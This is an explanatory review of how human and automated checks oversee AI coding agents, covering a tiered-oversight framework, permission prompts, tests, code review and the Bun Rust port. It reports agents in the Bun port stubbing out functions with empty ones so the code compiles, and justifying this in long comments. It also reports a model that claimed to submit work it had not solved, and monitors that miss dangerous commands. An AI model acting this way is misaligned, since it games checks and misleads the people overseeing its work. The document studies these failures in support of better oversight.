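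Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues built a coding assistant for AUMOVIO, a car-parts supplier (*Generation and Verification*, 2026). Developers can run its checking tool on any code themselves, without waiting for the agent to decide that a check is needed. The researchers designed it this way because they think a model is poorly placed to judge whether its own code needs scrutiny. Nine developers tried the assistant for two weeks and reported using the checking tool more than the tools for generating and editing code.

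However, the version the researchers used to score code only looks for text patterns and can't follow data through a program. Generated C code had fewer violations than the company's own production code, but the researchers attribute this to how the checker scores code rather than to better code. A team that based a TD1 rating on a good score would overestimate its chance of catching defects.

Model updates are another difficulty. Under DO-330, a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the version, requirements and operating environment stay the same. If the tool changes, the team must work out which checks to repeat. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues by analogy that AI governance documents should also lose their validity when conditions change. The same concern applies to a coding agent if its provider replaces the model behind it. LHP, an engineering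 consultancy, recommends treating the whole AI workflow as a tool under ISO 26262 and recording the prompt and the model's identity. With those records, a team could at least tell which model version produced which code.

ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists two pieces of upcoming official guidance: ISO 22440, a draft standard with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation document on AI planned for the end of 2026.

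### A rule for each change

Tool qualification applies to a tool in a particular use, but one coding agent's changes can vary widely in risk. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (GAIE), Kang (2026) proposes a framework that classifies each task separately. Kang, an employee of the cloud consultancy DoiT International, is the sole author of the June 2026 preprint.

GAIE places each task in one of three oversight tiers, which are classes of changes that must all pass the same control points. The classification uses four facts:

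- **Regulatory impact:** the task is strategic if it affects a function for which the regulator requires human oversight, and non-strategic otherwise.
- **Customer proximity:** the code affects customer-facing systems directly, supports them indirectly or is purely internal.
- **Reversibility:** the bank can fully, partly or not at all undo the change without harming customers.
- **Data sensitivity:** the information available to the agent while it writes the code is personal, business or public.

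The bank looks up regulatory impact in a registry of its functions. It finds customer proximity from a dependency graph, a map of which parts of the software rely on which others. The algorithm also uses a confidence score for the four values. It then applies the following tests in order and stops at the first one that gives a tier:

1. If the task is strategic, assign Tier 1.
2. If the code affects customers directly, assign Tier 2.
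3. If it affects them indirectly and involves personal data, assign Tier 2.
4. If it affects them indirectly and the change is irreversible, assign Tier 2.
5. If confidence is below a set threshold, assign Tier 1.
6. If the code is one dependency step from a strategic function, assign Tier 1. If it is further away but still connected, assign Tier 2.
7. Otherwise, assign Tier 3.

Tier 1 is the strictest. Each tier requires different work from people and leaves different evidence for auditors:

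| Tier | What people do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human in the loop | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then review the evidence and authorise deployment | Tier 2 evidence, plus the moment the agent handed over control, review times, reasons for the decision and any modifications |
| 2. Human over the loop | Approve deployment after the agent has written and tested the code | Tier 3 evidence, plus the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation |
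| 3. Automated with monitoring | Step in if monitoring finds a problem | Classification log, record of how the agent generated the code, test and security results, deployment record and monitoring data |

An auditor could use these records to confirm that a named person approved a change, but a careless approval would look much the same in them as a careful one. Kang suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers modify the code, which could help a bank notice a reviewer who approves everything within seconds.

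### Two changes at a bank

Kang illustrates the algorithm with a fictional bank, where one task is to change the threshold for approving credit. Credit approval is a strategic function, so the algorithm assigns Tier 1 without checking the other three facts. The agent stops, and a person reviews its proposed approach before it writes the code. A person must also authorise the deployment.

Another task is to update the screen that customers use to transfer money in the bank's mobile app. Kang classifies it as non-strategic, direct, fully reversible and involving business data. The first test doesn't assign it a tier, but the next test assigns Tier 2 because the task affects customers directly. The agent can write and test the new screen alone, and a person decides whether to deploy it.

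The algorithm stops before it examines what the transfer screen depends on. This causes a problem for two of the three theorems Kang states about the algorithm.

### Where the algorithm contradicts its theorems

According to the monotonicity theorem, raising any of the four risks never reduces oversight. Suppose a bank's transfer screen and an internal reporting tool handle the same kind of data and both call the service that approves transfers, which is a strategic function under the Bank of Thailand's rules. Both are then one dependency step from a strategic function. The screen gets Tier 2 because it is customer-facing. The reporting tool isn't, so it reaches the dependency test and gets Tier 1. If the bank then offers the tool directly to customers, it drops to Tier 2. This reduces oversight even though the risk has increased, so the theorem is false for the algorithm as printed.

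The fail-safety theorem has a similar problem. The theorem is that the algorithm will not give a task too little oversight if the four values are correct, or if the algorithm detects that they are uncertain. Low confidence should lead to Tier 1, but the confidence test comes after the rules that assign Tier 2, so a customer-facing task never reaches it. If the bank has little confidence that the transfer screen is non-strategic, the screen still gets Tier 2, although a mistake there could affect customers directly.

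The rule can assign too little oversight even when its input values are correct. Suppose an agent writes an internal job that permanently deletes old customer records from an archive, and sees some of those records while writing the code. The task is internal and irreversible, and it involves personal data. If it has no connection to a strategic function, the rule assigns it to Tier 3, and no human has to approve it. That conflicts with Kang's description of Tier 3 as being for tasks with low risk on every dimension.

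The remaining theorem, totality, is that every task gets exactly one tier. It holds because the final rule assigns Tier 3 to anything left over. This guarantee is weak because a rule that put every task in Tier 3 would also satisfy it.

The errors are easy to fix. The bank could run all the tests and use the strictest result instead of stopping at the first match. It would also need a new rule for irreversible internal tasks. Kang gives only proof sketches and lists machine-checked proofs as future work. Trying to write one would probably have exposed the ordering problem.

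A repaired algorithm would still depend on an accurate registry. Kang acknowledges that wrong information held with high confidence can put a task in the wrong tier. Kang therefore recommends first running the algorithm without letting it control anything, comparing its results with human judgement and adjusting the confidence threshold.

GAIE also leaves out much of what determines whether a check is worthwhile. Its four facts mostly concern the loss if something goes wrong, and include little about how likely the code is to contain a defect or how likely existing checks are to catch it. A 3-line change and a 3,000-line change to the same internal system can therefore get the same tier, and excellent tests don't affect the tier. ISO 26262, by contrast, gives engineers credit for good checks, which encourages them to add more.

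### Does the framework satisfy bank regulators?

GAIE's top tier comes from the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk. The policy requires human participation or oversight when a bank uses AI for strategic functions, including approving credit, opening accounts, and approving deposits, withdrawals or transfers. Kang applies the requirement to AI-written code that carries out those functions.

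That is a sensible precaution, but it extends the rule as Kang describes it. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan is using AI for credit approval, whereas one that uses an agent to write a conventional program with a fixed credit threshold is using AI to develop software, and the finished program may contain no AI. Kang argues that the bank remains responsible for the code whoever wrote it. This supports careful review, but it doesn't establish that the policy requires Tier 1.

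Kang also compares GAIE with the policy's individual requirements. Kang reports in one part of the preprint that GAIE addresses 9 of 10 applicable control domains, and in another that it covers all 17 applicable requirements. These counts are hard to reconcile, because a domain that GAIE doesn't address should contain at least one unmet requirement.

Kang compares GAIE in less detail with Singapore's principles for AI in finance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for managing AI) and the EU AI Act. For example, Kang links the EU Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems to Tier 1, but notes that GAIE doesn't cover the Act's conformity assessments. No regulator has confirmed any of these mappings, and Kang stresses that they don't amount to compliance. A bank could use them as a list of topics to discuss with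 its compliance team.

### The 91% speed estimate

Kang estimates that GAIE preserves about 91% of the speed of agents working without oversight. The figure is a weighted average. It assumes that 70% of tasks fall into Tier 3 and proceed at 98% of full speed, 20% fall into Tier 2 at 85%, and 10% fall into Tier 1 at 55%:

0.70 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.55 = 0.911

The arithmetic is right, but all six inputs are assumptions. More pessimistic assumptions give 84%, and more optimistic ones give 97%. This range shows how the answer changes with Kang's inputs. It isn't a margin of error around a measurement, and Kang says no production data exists.

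The estimate depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A payments team might have 20% of its tasks in Tier 3, 50% in Tier 2 and 30% in Tier 1. With the same speeds, the estimate falls to 79%.

A simple average of speeds also overstates the overall speed if the percentages are shares of the number of tasks. Suppose an agent has 100 tasks and each would take one hour without oversight. Under Kang's central assumptions, the tasks would take 70/0.98 + 20/0.85 + 10/0.55, or about 113 hours. That is 88% of full speed, compared with 91% from the simple average. The same correction lowers the pessimistic estimate from 84% to 78%.

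The Tier 1 speed looks especially doubtful. In another fictional example, Kang allows about four hours for lowering a loan threshold under Tier 1. If that is 55% of full speed, an unsupervised agent would need 2.2 hours for the same task, which seems long for what may be a change to one number. Some of the four hours may be waiting time when the team can do other work, so the true loss depends on how busy the reviewers are.

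If correcting the order of the algorithm's tests moved a quarter of Tier 2 tasks into Tier 1, Kang's central estimate would fall from 91.1% to 89.6%. This is a rough calculation from the model, but on these assumptions the bank would lose very little speed.

However, the estimate doesn't include defects. By the same calculation, a bank that put every task in Tier 3 would keep 98% of its speed, because the model leaves out the cost of a wrong loan decision or a failed transfer.

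### When can a bank relax its checks?

GAIE allows a bank to move work to a less strict tier after at least 20 consecutive clean deployments. Monitoring must have found no anomalies, reviewers must have rejected fewer than 5% of the changes, and the bank's compliance staff must agree. The work moves back to a stricter tier as soon as certain problems appear, such as an anomaly or a security incident.

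Twenty clean deployments are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If each deployment independently fails with probability p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)^20, which is about 5% when p is 14%. On the deployment record alone, the bank can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%. A kind of change that fails 5% of the time would still have a 36% chance of producing 20 clean deployments. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the bank would need about 299 clean deployments in a row.

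Even this assumes that monitoring finds every failure. If it finds only half of them, 20 clean deployments are compatible with a true failure rate of about 28%. It also assumes that past changes resemble future ones. Twenty small corrections to a screen's wording are little evidence of what will happen when an agent changes how the screen calculates a fee.

The other conditions help, but a low rejection rate, like a high acceptance rate, doesn't show that anyone read the code, so careless reviewers could help a bank qualify for even less review. Whoever gives the required compliance approval could notice this, provided they look at the reviews as well as the rejection rate.

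Safety standards also allow teams to use a tool's record as evidence. Pothon describes how an aviation team could start with limited use of a tool and later propose dropping other checks if the tool's service history shows that those checks never find errors. The team would still have to qualify the tool at a higher level. Under ISO 26262, evidence from past use must come from using the tool for the same purpose and in similar conditions. According to a table from TASKING, which sells tools for developing car software, the standard recommends such evidence at ASIL D, the highest risk level, but highly recommends testing the tool.

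GAIE's list of reasons for returning to a stricter tier doesn't include a new model version. A bank that deploys one change of a given kind each working day would need about 14 months to collect 299 clean deployments, and its provider might replace the model more than once in that time. The bank might never reach 299 if the count restarted with every new model, but without a restart, most of the evidence could come from a model the bank no longer uses.

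The number of clean deployments required before dropping a review should also depend on how much work a failure causes. In the earlier example, a 30-minute review caught 60% of defects. If an escaped defect causes 5 hours of work, the review is worthwhile only when more than about 17% of changes are defective, and 17 clean deployments would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. If an escaped defect causes 40 hours of work, the review is worthwhile when more than about 2% of changes are defective, and the bank would need 143 clean deployments before dropping it. GAIE's minimum of 20 is therefore reasonable for the 5-hour failure but far too low for the 40-hour one.

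## At which points in the work can generated code be checked?

An oversight tier is only a list of required checks, so its value depends on what each check can catch. Suppose a hotel-booking site wants to refund guests who cancel at least 48 hours before check-in, and a developer asks a coding agent to write the code. The change can then pass through seven control points: written instructions, approval of the agent's plan, a developer watching the agent work, permission prompts, automatic tests and style rules, human review, and monitoring after release.

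In this invented case, the agent's one mistake is to treat every check-in time as London time (the company's servers are in London) instead of the hotel's local time. For a hotel in Los Angeles, the refund deadline comes eight hours too early, and some guests who cancel in time get no refund. The code runs without errors, so the mistake is easy to miss.

### Three accounts of supervision

Sheridan's framework of *human supervisory control* describes how a person directs machines such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots. In its five stages, the supervisor plans the work, teaches the machine by turning the plan into instructions, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result.

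Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, adapted these stages to coding agents after observing 19 experienced developers. Each developer brought a task of their own, worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers built a draft framework from the first eight sessions and revised it as they compared it with the other eleven. The final version has seven stages:

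1. **Plan:** the developer sets the goal, limits and approach, often over several drafts.
2. **Monitor:** the developer follows the agent's work as it happens.
3. **Wait:** the developer leaves the agent running and does something else.
4. **Review:** the developer compares the finished work with what they wanted.
5. **Teach:** the developer tells the agent what to correct.
6. **Manual Fix:** the developer makes the correction by hand.
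7. **Update Assets:** the developer records lessons in files that will guide later tasks.

Developers can repeat these stages. They review the code again after the agent acts on their teaching or after they fix the code manually. If monitoring reveals a fundamental problem, they stop the agent and return to planning. The biggest change from Sheridan's version is that the first round of teaching disappears, because a plan in plain English already works as an instruction to the agent.

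The participants saw Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, and the researchers admit this may have influenced them. The resemblance between the two frameworks is therefore weak evidence that Sheridan's stages fit coding agents.

Park and colleagues also cite a simpler division of oversight by Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), who studied developers using software agents. Its four forms follow the order of the work. Developers can set limits in advance (a priori control), work out the plan with the agent (co-planning), watch the agent work (real-time monitoring) and inspect the result (post-hoc review).

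Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, group checks by how they work. Preventive guardrails, such as specifications, influence the code before the agent writes it. Executable guardrails, such as tests, run automatically on the code the agent produces. Human oversight covers what the team can't turn into a rule. Stolze and Strässle call the combination *layered supervision*, because no layer is enough on its own.

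The study draws on five interviews, with a survey of 50 computer science alumni as background. One researcher coded all the interviews, and one interviewee later became the paper's co-author. The study usefully describes what some teams do, but it didn't measure whether their code improved.

The table matches each control point to the nearest category in each account.

| Control point | Stolze and Strässle | Park and colleagues | Dhanorkar and colleagues |
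|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and specifications | Preventive | Plan, Update Assets | A priori control |
| Approval of the plan | Preventive | Plan | Co-planning |
| Watching and interrupting | Human | Monitor | Real-time monitoring |
| Permission prompts | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category |
| Tests and style rules | Executable | Part of Review | No separate category |
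| Human review | Human | Review | Post-hoc review |
| Monitoring after release | No separate category | No separate category | No separate category |

### Instructions and specifications

The agent starts with the developer's request, any specification, and often an instruction file with the project's standing rules. People write these documents, but they have an effect only if the agent follows them. A line saying that all booking deadlines use the hotel's local time could have prevented the refund mistake.

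Someone has to think of that line first, though. Instructions also fail when they are out of date or contradict the existing code. A software architect whom Stolze and Strässle interviewed said that weak specifications lead to weak code, because a model follows them where an experienced engineer would object. He estimated that two-thirds of the time now goes into refining the specification.

These practices were still uncommon in the survey, which ran in November and December 2025. Thirteen of the 50 respondents used instruction files, and six used a structured process that moved from requirements to design to tasks.

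Park and colleagues found more detailed practices in 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026. Some developers listed the files an agent could change and the things it must not touch. Others wrote down in advance what would count as finished, such as one named test passing with no changes outside one file. The researchers chose the threads with the most passages about supervision, so these developers are probably more careful than most.

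### Approving the plan

Before writing code, an agent can propose a list of steps for the developer to accept, change or reject. A wrong approach is easy to correct at this point because there is no code to undo. The developer might notice, for example, that the steps include building a new refund system when the site already has one.

A plan can also be too short to reveal the mistake. For example, the step "Compare the cancellation time with the check-in time" sounds right whichever clock the agent uses. A developer whom Park and colleagues observed said that a plan can't include everything they want, and that the agent fills the gaps with guesses that become visible only at review.

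Experienced developers seem to take this control point seriously. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* reports on observations of 13 developers and a survey of another 99, conducted between August and October 2025. All 11 of the observed developers who were building new features controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one asked the agent to polish a human-written plan.

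The developers also gave the agent only a few steps at a time. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median developer gave the agent an average of 1.8 steps per prompt. Working this way replaces one approval with many, and each gives the developer a chance to notice a problem.

The study can't show whether this care produced better software, because it didn't compare outcomes. The observations lasted only 45 minutes, and the survey, which recruited people through AI-related projects on GitHub, had a 6% response rate. Park and colleagues also leave open whether more planning reduces later correction.

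### Watching and interrupting

While an agent works, the developer can read its explanations, commands and edits, and can stop it at any time. Watching helps the developer catch an agent that is stuck or off task. For example, two of the 13 developers in the 2025 observations rejected software packages that their agents tried to install.

Supervising an agent as it works is weak protection if the developer isn't paying attention. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues read the agent's output for a while, did something else, then came back and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong. Another worked on other things or watched YouTube. Someone supervising the refund change would have to notice one line about time among hundreds as it appeared.

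Some teams use other agents to monitor the work. The architect interviewed by Stolze and Strässle used three planning agents and another agent that ranked their proposals, partly to detect when an agent had drifted from the plan. An agent can monitor work for longer than a person can, but it still needs a correct plan to compare the work with. If the plan doesn't mention time zones, comparing the refund code with it won't reveal a time-zone error.

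### Permission prompts

A permission prompt shows the developer one action, such as a command to delete files, and lets them approve or reject it. Prompts can stop an agent from destroying data or sending secrets to an outsider. They are much less useful for finding faulty logic, because an error like the refund mistake can occur without any dangerous command.

Developers approve nearly all of a coding agent's permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, which suggests that they give plans more thought, although some may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds.

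Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% for testers who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

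These testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may be more careful. Still, the fall during the session is hard to explain unless people stop reading. Users also start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses permission checks, which removes the control point altogether.

Anthropic's alternative, *auto mode*, uses a model to approve or block actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of a harder set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the company profits when customers let agents run for longer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

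Auto mode also leaves most of the code unchecked. Edits to files inside the project don't need the model's approval, partly because the developer can review them later. A team that replaces prompts with auto mode may be better protected against a deleted database, but it needs as much review as before to catch a wrong refund deadline.

### Tests and style rules

Automatic checks apply rules that people or agents have written to the code. A test runs the program and compares the result with an expected answer. A linter searches the code for forbidden patterns without running it. The team can set its systems to block any change that fails a check.

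*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues, from a gate, which can stop the work. An agent's own report is not a substitute for either. In an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks, one model submitted work in every trial but solved only 44% of them according to an external check.

Stolze and Strässle found teams using automatic checks for more than formatting. Some had added rules against duplicate code and against dependencies that broke the system's intended structure. One engineer's principle was to put any rule that matters into the linter. A team can also put the rule in the agent's instruction file, and the linter will still catch violations if the agent ignores the file.

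A check can be more useful when it runs early. One developer on Reddit had a script that ran the most relevant test after every edit, so the agent received any test failure before it built more on the broken code.

Automatic checks can't assess most design questions. If the agent also writes the refund tests, they may use London time, as the code does, and pass, whereas a test that someone else wrote for a Los Angeles hotel would fail immediately.

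### Human review

Reviewers receive the finished change, usually as a pull request with its test results, and approve it or ask for corrections. They can check whether the code does what the business wanted and fits the rest of the system, and whether it includes work nobody requested. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company has hotels abroad might well ask which time zone the refund code uses.

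Time is the main constraint. The architect in the study by Stolze and Strässle said that reviewing code an agent has generated in one go takes three to four times as long as generating it. At that ratio, three or four people would have to review constantly to keep up with one agent that generated code without stopping.

A manager at an energy company described a team whose AI-generated changes accumulated for several months without enough review. By the time the architectural problems became visible, the team had to discard a substantial feature and rebuild it. The manager thought that people writing by hand would have produced less code and might have noticed the problems earlier.

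Developers also tend to read less of the generated code when they are unfamiliar with the task. In the 2025 observations, nine developers working in areas they knew reviewed every change. Three others, working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the implementation and didn't necessarily read the code. Instead, they watched its decisions and tested the program's behaviour. Developers may therefore read code least when they are least able to predict what might be wrong with it.

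One response is to ask for less than full understanding. The engineer who favoured linter rules wanted systems to have *operational explainability*, meaning that developers can use logs, diagrams and similar tools to diagnose them without having read every line. The architect thought that the right standard depended on the stakes, and that nobody may need to understand the code in a short-lived prototype but someone should understand every statement in a database migration.

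### Monitoring after release

Once the change is live, the team can watch error reports, customer complaints and unusual results, and withdraw the change either manually or through an automatic alarm. Monitoring can catch mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but only after they have started to affect users. The refund mistake never crashes the program, so an alarm for crashes would miss it, but an alarm for a rise in rejected refunds at American hotels might catch it.

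A team can limit the damage by first releasing a change to a small share of users. Suppose the refund mistake would affect 20 guests a day after a full release, but only one a day after a release to 5% of guests. If one in five affected guests complains, an average of five lose their refunds by the first complaint in either case, but this takes about five days with the small release and six hours with the full one.

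A small release reduces the number of guests affected after the complaint. If the team needs a day to respond, the full release affects another 20 guests, compared with one for the small release. Releasing in stages is therefore most valuable when fixing or withdrawing a change takes a long time.

### How many defects escape?

Several weak checks can be strong together, as long as they miss different things. Suppose 100 defects enter the process, and plan approval catches 50% of those that reach it, tests catch 60%, and human review catches 40%. If the checks are independent, the number that escape is:

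100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 12

Now suppose the tests share the code's misunderstanding and catch nothing. The result is:

100 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 30

The team still nominally has three checks, but two and a half times as many defects get through. Adding another review that independently catches 40% of defects would reduce the number from 30 to 18. Making the tests independent again would reduce it to 12, so on these figures that is the better change.

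In practice, tests will share only some of the code's mistakes. If 25 of the 100 defects are misunderstandings that the tests can't catch, and the tests catch 60% of the other defects that reach them, an average of 16.5 defects escape, including 7.5 misunderstandings. Misunderstandings therefore make up a quarter of the original defects but almost half of those that reach users.

Anthropic's experiment offers a rough test of whether auto mode and human testers miss dangerous commands independently. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. At their usual rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught only six. The commands that auto mode missed may also have been harder for people to recognise. A team that multiplied the two miss rates would therefore overestimate its protection, though not by much in this case, because the testers caught so few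 commands anyway.

### The Bun port: a million lines in 11 days

The translation of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how these control points can be used when nobody can read all the code. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised the work, which took 11 days and used up to 64 agents at once.

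The final change in Sumner's rewrite of Bun in Rust added just over a million lines. Reading them at 200 lines an hour would take more than 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains what he did instead.

Sumner first worked out a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust in about three hours of discussion with a model. Agents wrote a second document on how the new program should manage memory. He read over both documents, then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

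At least two AI reviewers checked each change. They were told to look for faults and saw the code changes but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote them. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the first version in about two days, but none of it compiled. The compiler produced about 16,000 errors, which Sumner used as the agents' to-do list.

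For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the output and changed the process when he saw a recurring problem. At one point, the agents made code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Correcting the instructions was far quicker than finding and repairing each bad function by hand.

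The most important check was probably Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each main platform. It was written in TypeScript, so the team could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner merged the change only after the whole suite had passed on every platform, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests. He also read much of the code himself, comparing it with the original and checking that the AI reviewers were finding real differences.

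Even so, Sumner reports 19 known regressions, where something that worked before the port broke afterwards. All have since been fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a debug-only check, so Rust left it out of the release version. A reviewer comparing the original with the port would have seen almost identical lines. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in the code, with a comment saying it was temporary, and this sharply reduced the number of long filenames Bun could handle.

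After the merge, the team carried out 11 rounds of AI security review and began *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find failures. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 pull requests, which people reviewed. The new version also went into wide use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside a copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

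Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used one of its models before its public release, so he had reasons to present the project favourably. The count of 19 includes only regressions found by July. But the port shows that one engineer can supervise far more code than he can read, at least when a reliable older version of the program exists.

That condition makes the case hard to copy. Bun's tests predated the port, so they couldn't reflect the agents' misunderstandings of the Zig code. The hotel's refund feature has no older version and no existing tests. A team could give it two AI reviewers and a detailed guide, but someone would still have to know that the deadline depends on the hotel's clock.

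## What do reviewers need before they approve generated code?

Suppose the refund change came from a colleague who had maintained the booking system for six years. The reviewer would know how careful this person usually is, could ask why the code uses London time, and would expect an answer. If an agent wrote the change, the reviewer still has the test results, but they are weaker evidence if the agent also wrote the tests.

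Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for a paper published in October 2026. They asked matching questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. For human-authored ones, 77.9% of respondents said the author's track record influenced their initial trust, and 72.5% said the author's familiarity with that part of the system did. For AI-authored ones, the expertise of the person who prompted the AI mattered to 57.5%, while the AI tool's reputation mattered to only 32.3%.

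The person who prompts the AI only partly replaces an author. Just 44.1% of respondents gave weight to the prompter's familiarity with the system, although someone who knows the booking system is more likely to notice that code uses the wrong clock, regardless of who wrote it. The share who gave weight to the size of the change rose from 45.0% to 57.7%.

### What reviewers say they would do

Of the respondents, 64.9% initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving one. The table shows how some of their other answers changed.

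| Respondents' answers | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval while doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
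| Rewrite some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Stop reviewing if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents use tests more often on AI-authored code but are less willing to treat passing tests as a reason to approve it. These answers are consistent because tests can confirm that code does what the agent intended even when the intention is wrong. Running the agent's refund tests would not reveal the mistake, but working through one booking in Los Angeles would.

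Of the 225 people who answered an open question about what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve, 158 agreed that they were harder. The most common reason among those 158 was that the AI lacked knowledge of the project or its business rules (40.5%). Another 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

Much of the review process was the same for AI-authored and human-authored code, however. In both cases, respondents used about three methods to check difficult logic, and about 47% would stop reviewing if tests were missing or weak. More than a third trusted AI-authored changes at least as much as human-authored ones.

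Respondents described their own habits, and nobody observed them reviewing code. The question about human authors always came first, with the AI version on the same page, which may have encouraged contrasting answers. Respondents may also have pictured different changes for the two questions, such as a small fix from a trusted colleague and a sprawling pull request from an agent.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey with a similar weakness. Reviewers rated how willing they were to accept revisions without further explanation once the revisions had passed automatic tests. For added tests, 81 respondents rated the AI's revision lower than the human's and 39 rated it higher. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour), where 146 rated the AI's revision lower and 21 rated it higher. Tests can easily miss an unintended change in behaviour,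 so the extra caution has a practical basis. But the question about AI again came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation, so the paper treats the gaps as upper bounds.

### What reviewers do when they see an AI label

Experiments can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the code by showing people the same code under different labels. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. They varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the label attributed the revision to a human or an AI. They also accounted for whether the revision was correct.

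Complex code led participants to accept more incorrect revisions, but the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. The researchers also found no good evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity. The label could still have a small effect, but a team that wants to prevent bad approvals has better evidence for simplifying changes than for labelling them.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested how two labels affected code review by 447 Microsoft engineers. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. The commit message, a short note that accompanies a change, disclosed whether the code's author had used AI, and another label gave the author's job title as Level 1 or Principal. The researchers assigned both labels at random.

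Disclosing AI use lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.13 to a rise of 0.06. A senior title raised the same ratings by 0.18 and ratings of the code by 0.15, although the code was identical. The author's standing is therefore an imperfect guide to code quality, even for human work. A reviewer who can't use it loses some information but also avoids a source of bias.

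Other experiments have found a penalty for AI use. Butler and colleagues discuss a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to generate code, so familiarity with AI could explain the different results.

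The practitioner survey only weakly supports this explanation. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored pull requests reported a slightly smaller trust gap, but the typical gap was one point on the trust scale regardless of how many they had reviewed. Reviewing an agent's work may not build the same familiarity as using one every day.

The Microsoft result also conflicts with the survey less than it seems to. The disclosure named a human author who had used AI, and Rahman and colleagues would class that code as AI-assisted rather than AI-authored. The engineers rated the code and its author but didn't decide whether to approve the change. Some may have missed the disclosure, since only 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on AI-labelled code mentioned AI.

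Reviewers may be stricter with real agent pull requests because these are often large and nobody can explain them. An experiment that changes only the authorship label would miss this effect. Reviewers may also overstate how strict they are, and the existing studies can't rule this out.

Labelling code as generated might still help reviewers check the right parts of it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues tracked the eye movements and editor actions of 28 participants as they checked and repaired code written by a language model. Participants often didn't recognise that a model had written the code unless they were told. Those who knew did better at checking and repairing it.

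The generated code tended to have stronger syntax but weaker logic than human code, so a developer who knows it was generated might spend less time on the syntax. Both results could be right, because Singh and colleagues measured whether people accepted a revision, while Tang and colleagues studied how people found and fixed faults. Tang and colleagues' study was small, though, and Jarmak notes that it used short pieces of code in a laboratory.

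### How often does a person review the code?

GitHub records suggest that many pull requests from AI agents get little written review. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), 7,408 of 33,596 agent pull requests (22%) received feedback from a reviewer. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), 90.6% had no recorded review comments. The figures probably differ because the studies counted different kinds of feedback.

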